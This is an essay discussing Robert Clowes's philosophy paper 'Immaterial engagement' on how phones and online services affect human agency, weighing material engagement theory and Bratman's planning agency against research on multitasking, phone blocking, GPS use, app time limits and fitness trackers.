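# Robert Clowes's "Immaterial Engagement" and human agency on the internet

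## The paper and the ideas it builds on

"Immaterial engagement: human agency and the cognitive ecology of the internet" is a philosophy paper by Robert W. Clowes about how phones, apps and the online services behind them affect people's ability to run their own lives. The journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* published it online in February 2018 and in print in 2019. By then, some psychologists and popular writers had argued that the internet weakens attention, memory and self-control. Clowes thinks they portray people as far too passive. He asks how human agency, roughly the capacity to act on purposes of one's own, fits with this technology. He argues that some internet tools already help people make plans and keep to them, that others get in the way, and that it is too early to dismiss the internet. Whether a tool helps depends largely on whose plans it serves and on how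 far its user can see and change what it does.

IFILNOVA, the philosophy institute of NOVA University Lisbon, lists Clowes as a researcher and invited auxiliary professor. He received his doctorate from the University of Sussex in 2008 and works on the internet's implications for thought, knowledge and agency. The paper began as a talk at a Keble College workshop, "Creative Evolution: Mind, biosocial plasticity and material engagement", to which the philosopher of mind Shaun Gallagher and the Oxford archaeologist Lambros Malafouris had invited him. The journal then published the paper in a special issue on material engagement theory (MET), which holds that human thinking and agency arise in the interaction of brain, body and things rather than starting ready-made in the head. Malafouris originated the theory and wrote the introduction to the issue.

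Clowes uses the term Cloud-Tech for portable devices together with the online data and services they connect to. He says it differs from older aids to thought in a few ways. People carry it everywhere. It can record daily life almost without effort, whereas a diary or a filing cabinet took work to keep up. Its services also run artificial intelligence that operates more or less independently of what any one user is thinking. Clowes calls the engagement "immaterial" in his title because so much of this technology is out of the user's reach. The servers and cables are physical, but the user handles only a screen.

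### Cognitive ecology, the extended mind and scaffolding

Clowes writes from within 4E cognitive science, a family of approaches that treat the mind as embodied, embedded, enactive or extended. Its proponents disagree about a good deal, but they agree that nobody can explain thinking by looking at the brain alone. Clowes complains that most of them insist the environment matters but seldom examine the artefacts in it carefully, or fall back on analogies with the niches of other animals. He allows some exceptions, including the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's work on how thinking spreads across people and equipment.

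Hutchins also supplied the term "cognitive ecology" in the paper's subtitle. It means the set of mutually dependent tools, people and surroundings in which thinking takes place. Clowes illustrates this dependence with a wireless printer, which is useless without a wireless network, and notes that skill with a slide rule became largely obsolete once pocket calculators were in wide use. The question of what a single device does to "the mind" is therefore badly formed, since the answer varies with the other devices around it and with what its user has learned to do. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) urged his colleagues to shift their attention from local examples of tool use to whole ecosystems of this kind.

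The most famous of those local examples comes from *The Extended Mind*, in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. If she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then he believed it before he opened the notebook. In a commentary on the argument, the philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes the claim that outside devices such as a calculator can belong to a person's thinking processes from the claim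 that particular beliefs can sit outside the brain. She regards the second as more contentious.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny defends the rival view, scaffolding, on which most tools support thinking without being part of the mind. Otto's notebook would then be a very useful memory aid rather than part of his mind.

Clowes leans towards the extended mind. He suggests that it may sometimes make more sense to count people's digital memory stores as proper parts of them. But he does not rest his case on that, and says that "whichever approach we favour" we need a way of describing what particular artefacts contribute to thought. This seems right for most of his claims. If someone can coordinate six months of work only with a calendar app, the app has changed their ability to plan, whether or not it is part of their mind. The choice between the two views matters more for questions of ownership,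 such as whether to treat a company's change to the app as a change to the person.

Clowes is dissatisfied with cognitive ecology for another reason. It can guide researchers on where to look, he argues, but it doesn't explain how a new mental ability arises or how practice and skill contribute. A new tool can upset old habits while making new abilities possible, and there is no obvious way to describe that in the biological vocabulary of niches. He turns to MET to fill this gap.

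### Material engagement theory

Material Engagement Theory (MET) grew out of archaeology, and Clowes gives this as a main reason for choosing it. Archaeologists who study early thought have no living subjects to test, so they rely on pots, beads and stone tools. A theory built for their purposes has to account for the role of artefacts in thought from the start. The theory is also centrally about agency, which Clowes's opponents say the internet is eroding.

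Material engagement theory differs from the extended mind in its starting point. Clark and Chalmers begin with ordinary memories and beliefs and ask whether a notebook could hold one. In *Mind and material engagement*, his introduction to the special issue, Malafouris (2018) does not assume in advance where the mind is located. He writes that making a stone tool is a way of thinking, whereas the usual view treats the tool as a product of thinking that had already happened elsewhere. Clowes relies on both of Malafouris's standard cases.

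The first is a potter at the wheel. On the ordinary account, the potter forms an intention to make a certain vase, the brain turns that intention into commands to the muscles, and the hands make the vase. Malafouris objects that the clay hardly figures in this account. The spinning wheel flings the clay outwards while the fingers press it in and up. The pressure the wall can bear depends on how thick and wet it is at that moment, so each movement of the hand depends on what the last one did to the clay. In *At the Potter's Wheel*, Malafouris (2008) adds that potters can show how they do this but can say very little when asked how they judged the force of the grip. In his view, the hand and the clay guide each other equally. He calls what emerges between them material agency. He concludes that agency is "the relational and emergent product of material engagement", and that neither people nor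 things possess it by themselves.

Malafouris considers the obvious objection that the potter chose the clay and decided to make a vase, and that nobody blames the clay if the vase cracks in the kiln. He answers with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, and an intention in action, which exists only during the action. Malafouris ties agency to intention in action. He argues that a prior intention changes nothing in the world until someone acts on it, and that the potter could not have formed one without long experience of working with clay.

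This answer is more convincing about the potter's grip than about the intention to make a vase. A potter must know clay in order to want to make a vase, but this does not show that the clay had any share in the wanting. Malafouris concedes that potter and clay differ in important ways and that one of them may lead at times. Clowes needs only the weaker claim that what people can do, and some of what they come to intend, depends on the materials they have learned to work with.

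The other case concerns numbers. Human beings seem to start life with a rough sense of quantity. Malafouris's chapter *Grasping the concept of number* (2010) cites experiments in which infants could tell 8 items from 16 but not 8 from 12, and other animals have similar abilities. But he looks for the origins of exact arithmetic in small clay counters from the ancient Near East. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, in *Tokens and Writing*, dates the first counters to around 7500 BC, in a region from Syria to Iran. She interprets each shape as standing for one kind of goods: an egg-shaped counter for a jar of oil, a cone for a small measure of grain, a sphere for a large one.

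In *An Ecological Approach to Conceptual Thinking in Material Engagement*, Alessandroni, Malafouris and Gallagher (2024) set out the steps that Malafouris thinks followed. People first counted with the tokens themselves. Then they sealed tokens inside clay envelopes and marked the outside to show what was within. Later they drew pictures of tokens on flat tablets, and finally they wrote numerals. By then the sign for a quantity was separate from the sign for the goods, so the same "five" could go with oil or with sheep. Malafouris claims that the tokens "bring forth the numbers", rather than only recording numbers people already had in mind, because they turned quantity into something a person could pick up, group and take away.

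The sharpest archaeological challenge to the traditional story comes from Karenleigh Overmann, who works with MET herself. In *Updating the Abstract–Concrete Distinction in Ancient Near Eastern Numbers*, she rejects the old idea that token users could think only of "five jars" and never of five. She holds that numbers were abstract from the beginning, and that people in the region counted on fingers and tallies before they had tokens. The tokens were not always for counting, either. *Information Revolutions and Information Transitions*, a survey of the evidence from Iran, lists games and burial offerings among their possible uses. These findings weaken any claim that the tokens produced the idea of number from nothing. They are much less of a problem for Clowes, who claims only that the tokens helped people extend a basic number sense into advanced mathematics. Overmann herself thinks that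 number concepts changed as the materials for counting changed.

The tokens also illustrate what Malafouris calls metaplasticity, the way brains and material culture reshape each other. People make a tool, using it changes their brains and habits of thought, and people with the new habits make new tools. Malafouris says that MET deals mainly with slow processes of this sort, over a lifetime or over the evolution of the species. This focus fits Cloud-Tech awkwardly, because the tokens changed people's thinking over thousands of years, while the smartphone had been a mass product for about ten years when Clowes was writing. So although he cites the tokens as proof that artefacts can give rise to new abilities, his method is closer to the potter example, in that he looks closely at single episodes in which a practised person uses a particular thing.

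### Strong agency

People who worry about the internet fear that they can no longer finish a book or stick to a decision. This is a different side of agency from a potter's feel for wet clay, and for it Clowes draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman argues that human agency goes beyond the simple purposiveness of an animal stalking its prey. Clowes calls this further capacity strong agency, or planning agency, and quotes Bratman's three marks of it: people reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance that organise what they do over time, and they see themselves as lasting agents who begin, develop and complete projects.

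Suppose a woman decides in January to take a Portuguese exam in June. Along with this plan, she adopts a policy, a standing rule for her own conduct, of studying for half an hour every evening. She assumes that she will be the same person in the exam room, and that the dull evenings in February are part of the same undertaking. When she notices in March that she has skipped a week, she asks herself whether she still wants to learn the language or has just been tired, and then either renews the policy or changes it. A creature that only pursued its immediate goal could do none of this. Bratman thinks that the three capacities tend to come together, as they do here, where she needs to have made a plan before she can reflect on it.

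Clowes treats strong agency as a special, reflective form of material agency, on a continuum with the potter's skill, and holds that it too grows out of dealings with things. Joining Bratman to Malafouris takes some care, because their accounts of agency are in tension. Bratman's agent persists for months and governs herself by intentions formed long before she acts, the very intentions Malafouris sets aside. Malafouris also calls the human awareness of agency largely an illusion, and writes that "there is no agent apart from the action." Clowes never discusses that remark, and he could hardly accept it as it stands, since he wants to recover a sense of human agency that he thinks the critics of the internet have lost. He can take from MET an account of where the ability to plan comes from, but he has to leave out the suggestion that there is no lasting planner.

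## The claim that the internet weakens attention, memory and self-control

The American technology writer Nicholas Carr made one of the best-known cases against the internet in *The Shallows* (2010). He argues that brains adapt to whatever people do most. Readers of printed books had trained themselves to follow one line of thought for hours. On the web, the same people face links, alerts and open windows, and must keep deciding whether to look at them. They get better at skimming and switching, while their capacity for long, quiet thought weakens from lack of use. Carr calls the result the "juggler's brain".

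The neuroscientists Kep Kee Loh and Ryota Kanai raised a similar worry in *How has the internet reshaped human cognition?* (2015). The paper linked heavy internet use to shallow reading, rapid shifts of attention and poorer executive function, the mental control of attention and action. People use this control to plan, keep a check on their behaviour and resist distractions.

Strong agency depends on attention, memory and self-control. If years of switching between apps had weakened them, the woman with the Portuguese exam could still adopt her plan in January, but she would be much less likely to keep to it or to stop and ask why she hadn't. Clowes agrees that someone with impaired executive function would be a weaker and less coherent agent. He disputes only the evidence that the internet causes such impairment.

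### Attention

Much of that evidence goes back to a study that Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner published in 2009. According to Schmid (2009), in *Folks who multitask the most aren't so good at it, study says*, they asked 262 undergraduates how often they used two media at once, then compared unusually heavy multitaskers with unusually light ones. In one test, participants had to remember a few target shapes and ignore others around them. The distractors made no difference to the 22 light multitaskers, but the 19 heavy multitaskers did worse as the number of distractors rose. In other tests, with 15 people in each group, the heavy multitaskers raised more false alarms in a memory task and were slower at switching between tasks. The researchers had expected heavy multitaskers to be better at something. "We kept looking for what they're better at, and we didn't find it," Ophir told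 Stanford News (2009).

Loh and Kanai (2014) scanned the brains of 75 adults and found that heavier multitaskers had less dense grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling attention.

Clowes replies that both findings are correlations, and that people whose attention was already scattered may be drawn to using several media at once. He complains that this point is "almost never mentioned", which is a little unfair to Loh and Kanai, who say in their abstract that they cannot tell which causes which. He adds that changes in the brain are not alarming in themselves, since learning any complex skill rewires neural circuits.

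He also cites two studies from 2013 that did not find the same deficits. Alzahabi and Becker found that heavy multitaskers switched between tasks more easily than light ones. Minear and colleagues found no difference in switching, but their study only partly supports Clowes, because their heavy multitaskers scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and described themselves as more impulsive. Those differences fit his suggestion that a certain kind of person takes to multitasking, but not the idea that heavy multitaskers are just like everyone else.

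Later work has mostly strengthened his case against Ophir's study. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* (2017), Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein ran the original test programs on two new groups of students. Only 5 of their 14 comparisons gave the same result as Ophir's. They then pooled 39 results from this literature and found a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, whereas Ophir's main differences had ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2, which is large for psychology. Small studies with big effects were suspiciously common, a sign that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the pooled difference to 0.07 by one method and practically zero by another. A study would need 428 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.17.

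Parry and le Roux (2021), in *"Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers" Ten Years On*, pooled 118 results and found mixed evidence. When people rated their own everyday lapses, the correlation with multitasking was about 0.20. On laboratory tests it was 0.09, and 0.03 after a similar correction for publication bias. They could not distinguish the correlation from zero for ignoring distractions, the subject of the finding that made Ophir's study famous. But on tests of working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, the correlation was still about 0.18, with no sign of publication bias. Heavier multitasking may therefore be associated with weaker working memory, although a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation between people.

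A high score on Ophir's questionnaire is also poor evidence of heavy internet use. The questionnaire covers twelve kinds of media, including print, television and music, so a person who reads magazines in front of the television counts as a multitasker. It also measures the share of media time that people spend multitasking rather than the amount. As Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein point out, someone who multitasks for one hour a day can get the same score as someone who does it for sixteen. Ophir's study and the failed replications are therefore both weak evidence about whether the internet does harm.

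The question of lasting damage is still open. Abrahamse, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *Media-Multitasking and Attentional Control*, observe that most studies still measure people only once. Such studies cannot show whether multitasking weakens attention, people with weak attention multitask more, or heavy multitaskers simply choose to spread their attention widely. An experiment by le Roux and Parry (2019), in *Investigating Differences in the Attention Distribution Strategies*, fits the third explanation fairly well. In it, 1,063 students played a simple browser game beside an irrelevant banner, about which they received no instructions. Heavy multitaskers attended to the banner whatever its content, while light multitaskers were more selective. A difference in habit could produce that result without any loss of capacity.

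Researchers do broadly agree that using media during another task makes people worse at that task while they are doing it. *Mobile multitasking in learning* (2025), a meta-analysis of phone distraction, found that distracted participants remembered less of a lecture, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Clowes says little about these short-term effects. He concentrates on whether the internet has permanent effects, but a plan can fail without any. For example, a student who loses every evening to her phone will not learn Portuguese, even if the phone does no harm to her anterior cingulate cortex.

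Some newer research looks at particular services. *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes a review in which heavier users of short videos had poorer attention and more anxiety and depression, which is again an association. According to esanum's *TikTok and Co*, an account of a review on the same subject, the links were strongest where researchers measured use with addiction scales. These scales include questions about loss of control, so their scores are bound to correlate somewhat with poor self-control.

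### Blocking the internet on phones

An experiment can separate cause from effect by changing people's access to the internet and measuring the results. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked their phones' internet access for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. They randomly assigned people to start at once or to wait two weeks as a comparison group.

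In the study, average screen time in the group that started the block immediately fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. Participants also did better on a computer test of sustained attention. Castelo and colleagues liken the gain to reversing ten years of age-related decline, or to about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.56 on a standardised scale of change, which they describe as larger than the average effect of antidepressants. That comparison favours the phone block, because antidepressant trials usually measure improvement over a placebo, and there is no placebo for losing internet access.

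MD Psych Foundation's *Blocking internet on mobile devices for two weeks improves subjective well-being* reports that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: well-being, mental health and attention. This figure also sounds better than it is, because about 87 per cent would have done so by chance if each outcome had been as likely to get worse as to get better, independently of the others. The average changes are much better evidence.

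Many participants did not do what the researchers asked. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that 57 per cent installed the app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. The journalist Pamela Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block on for at least ten days had started with better attention and mental health than the rest. Participants also knew that the study was about smartphones, and may have tried harder on the tests or described their moods more positively. However, Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that people who complied only partly still improved, though by less.

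Clowes could fairly say in 2018 that the critics were relying on correlations. Even with these weaknesses, the trial's random assignment makes that reply much harder to use against the claim that ordinary use of mobile internet lowers people's attention.

The trial also counts against one of Clowes's more hopeful suggestions. He thought that the multitasking habit might belong to an early period, when people sat at desktop computers with many windows open. A phone usually shows one app at a time, for one task, and he suggested that phones might already be producing very different patterns of thought. But the trial removed the internet only from phones, and attention improved, so seeing one app at a time evidently doesn't protect attention much if people pick up the phone all day.

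The trial better supports his broader point about permanence. If attention can improve in two weeks, at least part of the trouble comes from how people are currently living rather than from lasting damage to their brains. Participants spent more time with other people, exercising and outdoors, which may explain some of the benefit. This fits the ecological view in Clowes's paper that a device's effect depends on what else is going on around it. The trial could not test Carr's larger claim about what decades of internet use do to the mind.

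### Memory

The best-known study of memory and the internet is by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011). They had students type trivia statements into a computer. Students who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than students who believed it would save them. In another experiment, the computer showed students which folder it had saved each statement in. They could recall the folder for about half of the statements, but could recall only about a quarter of the statements themselves. Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that people who expect to be able to look something up tend to remember where it is instead of what it says. Wegner had earlier described something similar between people, as when one member of a couple keeps track of birthdays and the other keeps track of bills.

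Adrian Ward, who worked with Wegner, is more pessimistic. He compares the internet to junk food, an unnaturally strong version of something people evolved to seek out. He argues that people treat it as an expert on everything and so store less in their own memory. In experiments from 2013, he also found that people who had answered questions with Google's help mistook the internet's knowledge for their own. They rated their own memory more highly and expected to do well later without Google.

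Clowes makes two replies to Sparrow. One is the philosopher Richard Heersmink's objection that the experiments used computers that were not online, so we may not learn much about the internet from them. The objection is correct but weaker than it seems, because a person who trusts a folder on a hard disk would presumably trust a search engine too. The fact that the computers were offline supports a more useful point. If an ordinary folder produces the effect, the effect is not peculiar to the internet, and a filing cabinet or a well-kept notebook might produce it too.

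The other reply is that forgetting what one has safely stored may be a sensible use of limited memory. Clowes relies on Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015), who had people study one file of words and then another. People remembered more of the second file if they had saved the first before opening it. Saving apparently freed them to concentrate on the new words.

Attempts to repeat Sparrow's work have had mixed results. Her first experiment suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of computers, because words such as "Google" then slowed them down in a colour-naming task. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this when they repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Her finding that people remember saved information less well than erased information has held up better, but Schooler and Storm (2021) found this effect only when people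 had reason to trust the computer to save the information. This is good evidence for Clowes's reading, since people seem to memorise less when the alternative is more reliable.

Clowes's answer to Ward is weaker. He cites the finding about misplaced confidence as a sign of how closely people have integrated these tools into their thinking, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge belongs to the user. But to plan, people need a fair idea of what they can do alone. If the language student looks up every verb on her phone and comes to believe that she knows them, she will stop revising too soon and will not be able to recall them in an exam where phones are forbidden.

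### The impact thesis

Clowes thinks the critics start from a mistaken assumption about the mind. He counts the word "impact" at least 18 times in Loh and Kanai's 2015 review, and uses the name "impact thesis" for the view that the internet acts on passive minds in one direction, mostly for the worse. The metaphor implies that a person's abilities were already complete inside the head before the technology affected them, an assumption that conflicts with material engagement theory.

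The criticism is fair to much writing about the internet, but it fits Carr poorly. Carr thinks that people learned deep attention from printed books, rather than having it naturally, and can lose it when they read in other ways. This is close to Malafouris's own idea that brains and material culture reshape each other. Clowes does have a case against Carr on the other half of that idea, because Carr gives much less weight to how people alter their tools, drop some of them and write software to control the rest.

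A better metaphor can't settle whether the internet leaves people worse off. Even if potter and clay shape each other, the potter may still pick up bad habits from years of working with poor clay. Material engagement theory doesn't rule that out, and Clowes doesn't claim that it does. He grants for the sake of argument that browsing the web encourages multitasking and can distract people from what they set out to do, but he denies that this is a deep and permanent feature of the internet.

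Proof of harm would therefore not refute Clowes. The phone trial compared phones used normally with phones that had no internet. It did not compare different apps, or users who had silenced their alerts with users who had not, and Clowes thinks these differences matter most. Finding the same loss across different tools and user habits would seriously undermine his view.

Since the trial, Clowes has to argue that the harm is not inevitable, which is a much weaker defence than arguing that it has not been shown. The possibility of avoiding harm helps people only if they can change their habits and how they set up their phones. Three-quarters of the participants did not manage two weeks without mobile internet, even though the researchers had given them an app to help.

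## Clowes's claim that internet tools can build human agency

Clowes bases his hopes for internet tools on a general view of where planning comes from. He never sets the argument out as a list, but it has roughly five steps:

1. Human mental abilities have always depended on artefacts, and some did not exist until people had made the artefacts and learned to use them.
2. The planning agent that Bratman describes depends on artefacts too, although Bratman largely ignores them.
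3. Strong agency is therefore a reflective form of material agency, which people develop through their dealings with things.
4. When the things change, what people can plan and carry out may change as well, for better or worse.
5. So the internet's new artefacts may extend strong agency as well as erode it, and we have to look closely at particular tools to find out which.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. One of Bratman's favourite examples is an author who plans a book, keeps to the plan and occasionally reinterprets it. Clowes pairs this with a story from Andy Clark's *Being There* (1997), in which a writer called John credits his brain for a very good day. Clark imagines the brain declining the credit, because all it did was react to some old notes with a few fragments and criticisms. John wrote these in the margins, copied the fragments onto clean sheets in a new order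 and reacted to those, and his good ideas came from many rounds of this process. Clark adds that writing an idea down holds it steady, so the writer can return to it in another mood and try changes without losing the original.

Bratman's author is presumably in the same position. An outline lets her compare this week's chapter with what she meant to write a year ago, which would be very hard to do from memory.

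This shows that writing a book depends on paper or a screen, but not that all planning depends on artefacts. People who cannot write still prepare journeys months ahead and keep vows. Clowes could answer that they rely on other things, such as stores, tallies and landmarks, but he would have to show it, and in the paper he mostly poses the general claim as a question. His conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because even if artefacts support only long and complicated plans, new ones could still make more such plans possible. Bad tools could also do more damage to people whose planning depends on tools.

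### Finding a restaurant

Clowes applies material engagement theory to phones by closely describing an example, as Malafouris does with the potter. His example is using Google Maps to walk to a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. The user types or speaks the destination, the phone exchanges data with distant servers, and a route appears. From then on, the user seems simply to follow instructions.

But the phone often locates its user only roughly. So the user walks a little way up the road, perhaps turns left, and watches the map until the route makes sense. Clowes calls this walking an epistemic action, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's term for something people do to gain information rather than to get nearer their goal. The user learns from how the map responds to walking, much as the potter learns from how the clay responds to touch. Practised users also learn to allow for a slow network or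 an awkward interface, perhaps without noticing that they do. They can also overrule the app, as Clowes does when he is driving in countryside he knows and it directs him over rough ground.

Clowes concludes that Cloud-Tech is "neuro-compatible", as clay is. Malafouris coined the word for materials that "afford the flow of noetic activity beyond skin and skull", meaning that people can think by handling them, and that handling them can change both people's brains and their culture. Clowes argues that looking, swiping and walking form one process of this kind with what happens on the phone. The label doesn't add much to the example, though. It applies wherever a person and a thing form such a loop, whether or not the person benefits, so it might well apply to a slot machine.

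Another weakness of the example is that much of the skill in it comes from the app's faults. Clowes partly admits this when he says that finding one's way with a phone is skilful "at least in present conditions". *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load* describes map displays that locate the user automatically and give turn-by-turn directions. It suggests that people using them probably follow the route rather passively and pay less attention to the streets. If the phone already has an exact position, nobody needs to take the exploratory walk. Potters never lose their part in the work, because clay does not improve in this way.

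Research on navigation gives the worry some support. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Laura Miola and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that people who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well and to rate their own sense of direction lower. GPS use could be the cause or the effect, since people who get lost easily have good reason to use it. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tried to find out which by testing 50 drivers and retesting 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory, and a poor opinion of their own sense of direction did not seem to be why they used it more. The result is only suggestive because so few people were retested.

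How people use GPS may matter as much as how often they use it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* compared drivers by the situations in which they used it. The groups differed on only one cognitive test, which measured source memory, the ability to remember where a piece of information came from. Drivers who kept GPS as a backup in case they forgot a route averaged about 84, against 91 for drivers who did not use it. Those who used it for everyday journeys to familiar places averaged 90. The most likely explanation is that people with unreliable memories keep a backup, in which case GPS is supporting the people who most need it. However, the differences were small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between drivers. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that there has been very little research on how people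 use these systems.

The most common GPS questionnaire distinguishes reliance from dependence. According to *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, it measures reliance by how often people use GPS in various situations, and dependence by whether they feel anxious or tend to get lost without it. Clowes's view is compatible with heavy reliance. He could even say that a dependent user gets to more places with the phone than without it. That is true, and it is enough for someone who just wants to get to dinner, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the city.

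### What the user cannot handle

The restaurant example concentrates on what happens at the screen, but much of what shapes the interaction happens elsewhere. This is the difficulty the paper's title refers to. Clowes uses the term "data shadow" for the stored record of a user's past activity, location, installed apps and settings. Users leave some of this record unintentionally. The interaction also depends on huge stores of data about other people, the computers that process that data, and companies' policies and design decisions.

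In his introduction to the special issue, Malafouris asks what "immateriality" could mean in material engagement theory, since he uses "material" for the intertwining of mind and matter rather than for matter alone. By that standard a data shadow is no less material than clay, but the user can't handle it directly. A potter who presses too hard feels the wall of the pot give way and learns from it. Someone who gets a poor list of restaurants may not know whether an old search, their location or a recent change by the company caused it. They can't easily find out by experimenting, because the service may respond differently the next day.

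Clowes replies that potters get the pot they want even though they cannot explain what they do with clay, so skill at the surface of a technology can sometimes be enough. This is reasonable where the surface gives quick and consistent feedback, as a map usually does for someone walking. It is much less convincing where feedback is slow or misleading, and Clowes himself thinks that tools whose workings stay hidden are unlikely to contribute much to strong agency.

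### StayFocusd, Kids Place and Fitbit

Clowes then turns from finding a place to running a life, and describes three tools. Two of them come from his own household.

Clowes uses StayFocusd, an extension for the Chrome browser, to set a daily time limit for a list of sites unrelated to his work, including Facebook and the *Guardian*. When he has used up his time, the extension replaces whatever page he is reading with a message. He has set himself a policy in Bratman's sense, and the software enforces it. Clowes calls the extension "part of my own extended mechanisms of self-control".

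Kids Place uses similar features for a different purpose. Clowes installed it on his six-year-old son's tablet, where it sorts apps into groups such as "Play and Learn" and "Bedtime and Reading". Each group has its own time limit and permitted hours. Minecraft is in its own group, and the boy may not play it before school or after 8.30 in the evening. He knows some of the rules but did not make them. Clowes admits it is hard to argue that the app directly adds to his son's agency. However, it has led the two of them to discuss how the boy spends his time, and Clowes hopes it will help him develop self-control later.

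Both apps count minutes and close things, so to judge whether a tool strengthens its user's agency, we need to know who made the rule as well as how the tool works.

The third tool, the Fitbit, is a wearable device that records steps, sleep and heart rate. Its owner can adopt a policy of walking a set number of steps a day, check the figures, and change the target if it proves too easy or too hard. Unlike StayFocusd, the Fitbit doesn't enforce a decision, but its data gives the owner reasons to reconsider one, which involves the reflective side of strong agency. Clowes thinks that competing with friends also helps people keep going.

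Malafouris (2026), in *People Are STRANGE*, calls stone knapping "the prehistoric equivalent of self-tracking". Each blow leaves a scar on the stone, so the toolmaker has a lasting record of their own movements, which they could not get from bodily feeling alone. He thinks such records helped early humans to recognise themselves as the source of their actions. The comparison fits Clowes's view that seeing what one has done is part of becoming a planner. But the knapper could see and touch the whole record, whereas a Fitbit sends data to a company that may have its own uses for them.

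### Trials of limits and trackers

Clowes offers these tools as personal illustrations. He has no data on whether they work for other people or how long they kept working for him. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song have since tested the first kind of tool in a large trial, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, so people could not raise it on impulse. Over twelve weeks, without being paid to cut back, people who could set limits spent 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day on social media, browsers and YouTube than people who could not.

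This is better evidence for Clowes than anything in his paper, because the participants chose their own limits. Allcott and his colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. If so, the limits dealt with only about half of the problem.

Activity trackers have been studied more extensively. Ferguson, Olds and colleagues (2022) brought together 39 earlier reviews, covering about 164,000 people, in *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*. Trackers added roughly 1,800 steps and 40 minutes of walking a day, and users lost about a kilogram. The effects on activity ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is respectable for a wearable device. However, many of the programmes also included coaching or advice, so the gains cannot be attributed to the trackers alone.

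*Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*, by Eric Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), reports a trial in Singapore that randomly assigned 800 employees to a Fitbit, a Fitbit with cash rewards, a Fitbit with rewards for a charity, or no tracker. After a year, the group with only a Fitbit was doing about 37 minutes more moderate or vigorous exercise a week than the group with no tracker. The cash group, who were paid for reaching step targets during the first six months, were the most active while the payments lasted, but by the end of the year they no longer had a clear lead over people without trackers. That fits Clowes's view that it matters whose policy a tool serves, although one trial is thin support for so general a claim. The Fitbits also had no measurable effect on weight or blood pressure, and most people had stopped wearing them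 by the end of the year, so they could do little to support a lifelong project.

### Exercising self-control or replacing it

When StayFocusd closes the *Guardian*, Clowes stops reading because the page is gone, not because he has resisted the temptation to read on. A sceptic could say that the software removes his need for self-control, as a locked cupboard removes a child's need to resist biscuits.

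Clowes can draw a good reply from Bratman. Resisting temptation on the spot is only one way to govern oneself. People can also exercise self-control in advance, for example by not buying biscuits so that there are none in the house. Clowes noticed a pattern in his behaviour, decided that he did not want it to continue and arranged his working day accordingly, and Bratman counts these activities as strong agency.

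The reply works for the moment when a person sets the limit, but it is less clear whether it still holds months later. By then the person may have forgotten the rule and so no longer be reflecting on it. The rule may also stop suiting them. If Clowes needed a newspaper article for a lecture, for example, the extension would still apply the old limit. To support strong agency, a blocker should probably make its owner review the rule from time to time and let them change it, though not so easily that the limit becomes useless.

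Clowes also makes two claims that need different evidence. He claims that the software extends his own self-control, which requires only that it works while he has it installed. The trial by Allcott and his colleagues supports that. He also hopes that the software will train an ability in his son that lasts after the tablet has gone. There is some evidence that new habits can outlast the measures that produced them. Another group in the same trial was paid to cut their phone use over three weeks, and they still used their phones less for weeks after the payments ended. In the phone-blocking trial too, average screen time stayed below its starting level after the block. But people may use their phones less because they are less tempted, without having become better at resisting temptation. Neither trial studied six-year-olds, so Clowes's hope for his son is unconfirmed.

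### Is "material agency" the right notion?

Philosophers have most disputed the third step of the argument, which makes strong agency a form of material agency. In *What's the Matter with cognition?*, Drain and Theiner (2017) want to bring Malafouris's theory closer to the tradition of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who studied how children acquire abilities with the help of other people and cultural tools. They would replace material agency with "materially-scaffolded agency", in which the person is still the agent and things support what the person does.

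In *Process, habit, and flow*, published in the same special issue as Clowes's paper, Ransom objects that the notion of scaffolding is too weak to capture how material culture shapes agency, and that it still treats the feeling of being in charge as the mark of real agency. He argues that agency is a process, and that flow, the experience of being wholly absorbed in an activity, captures it better.

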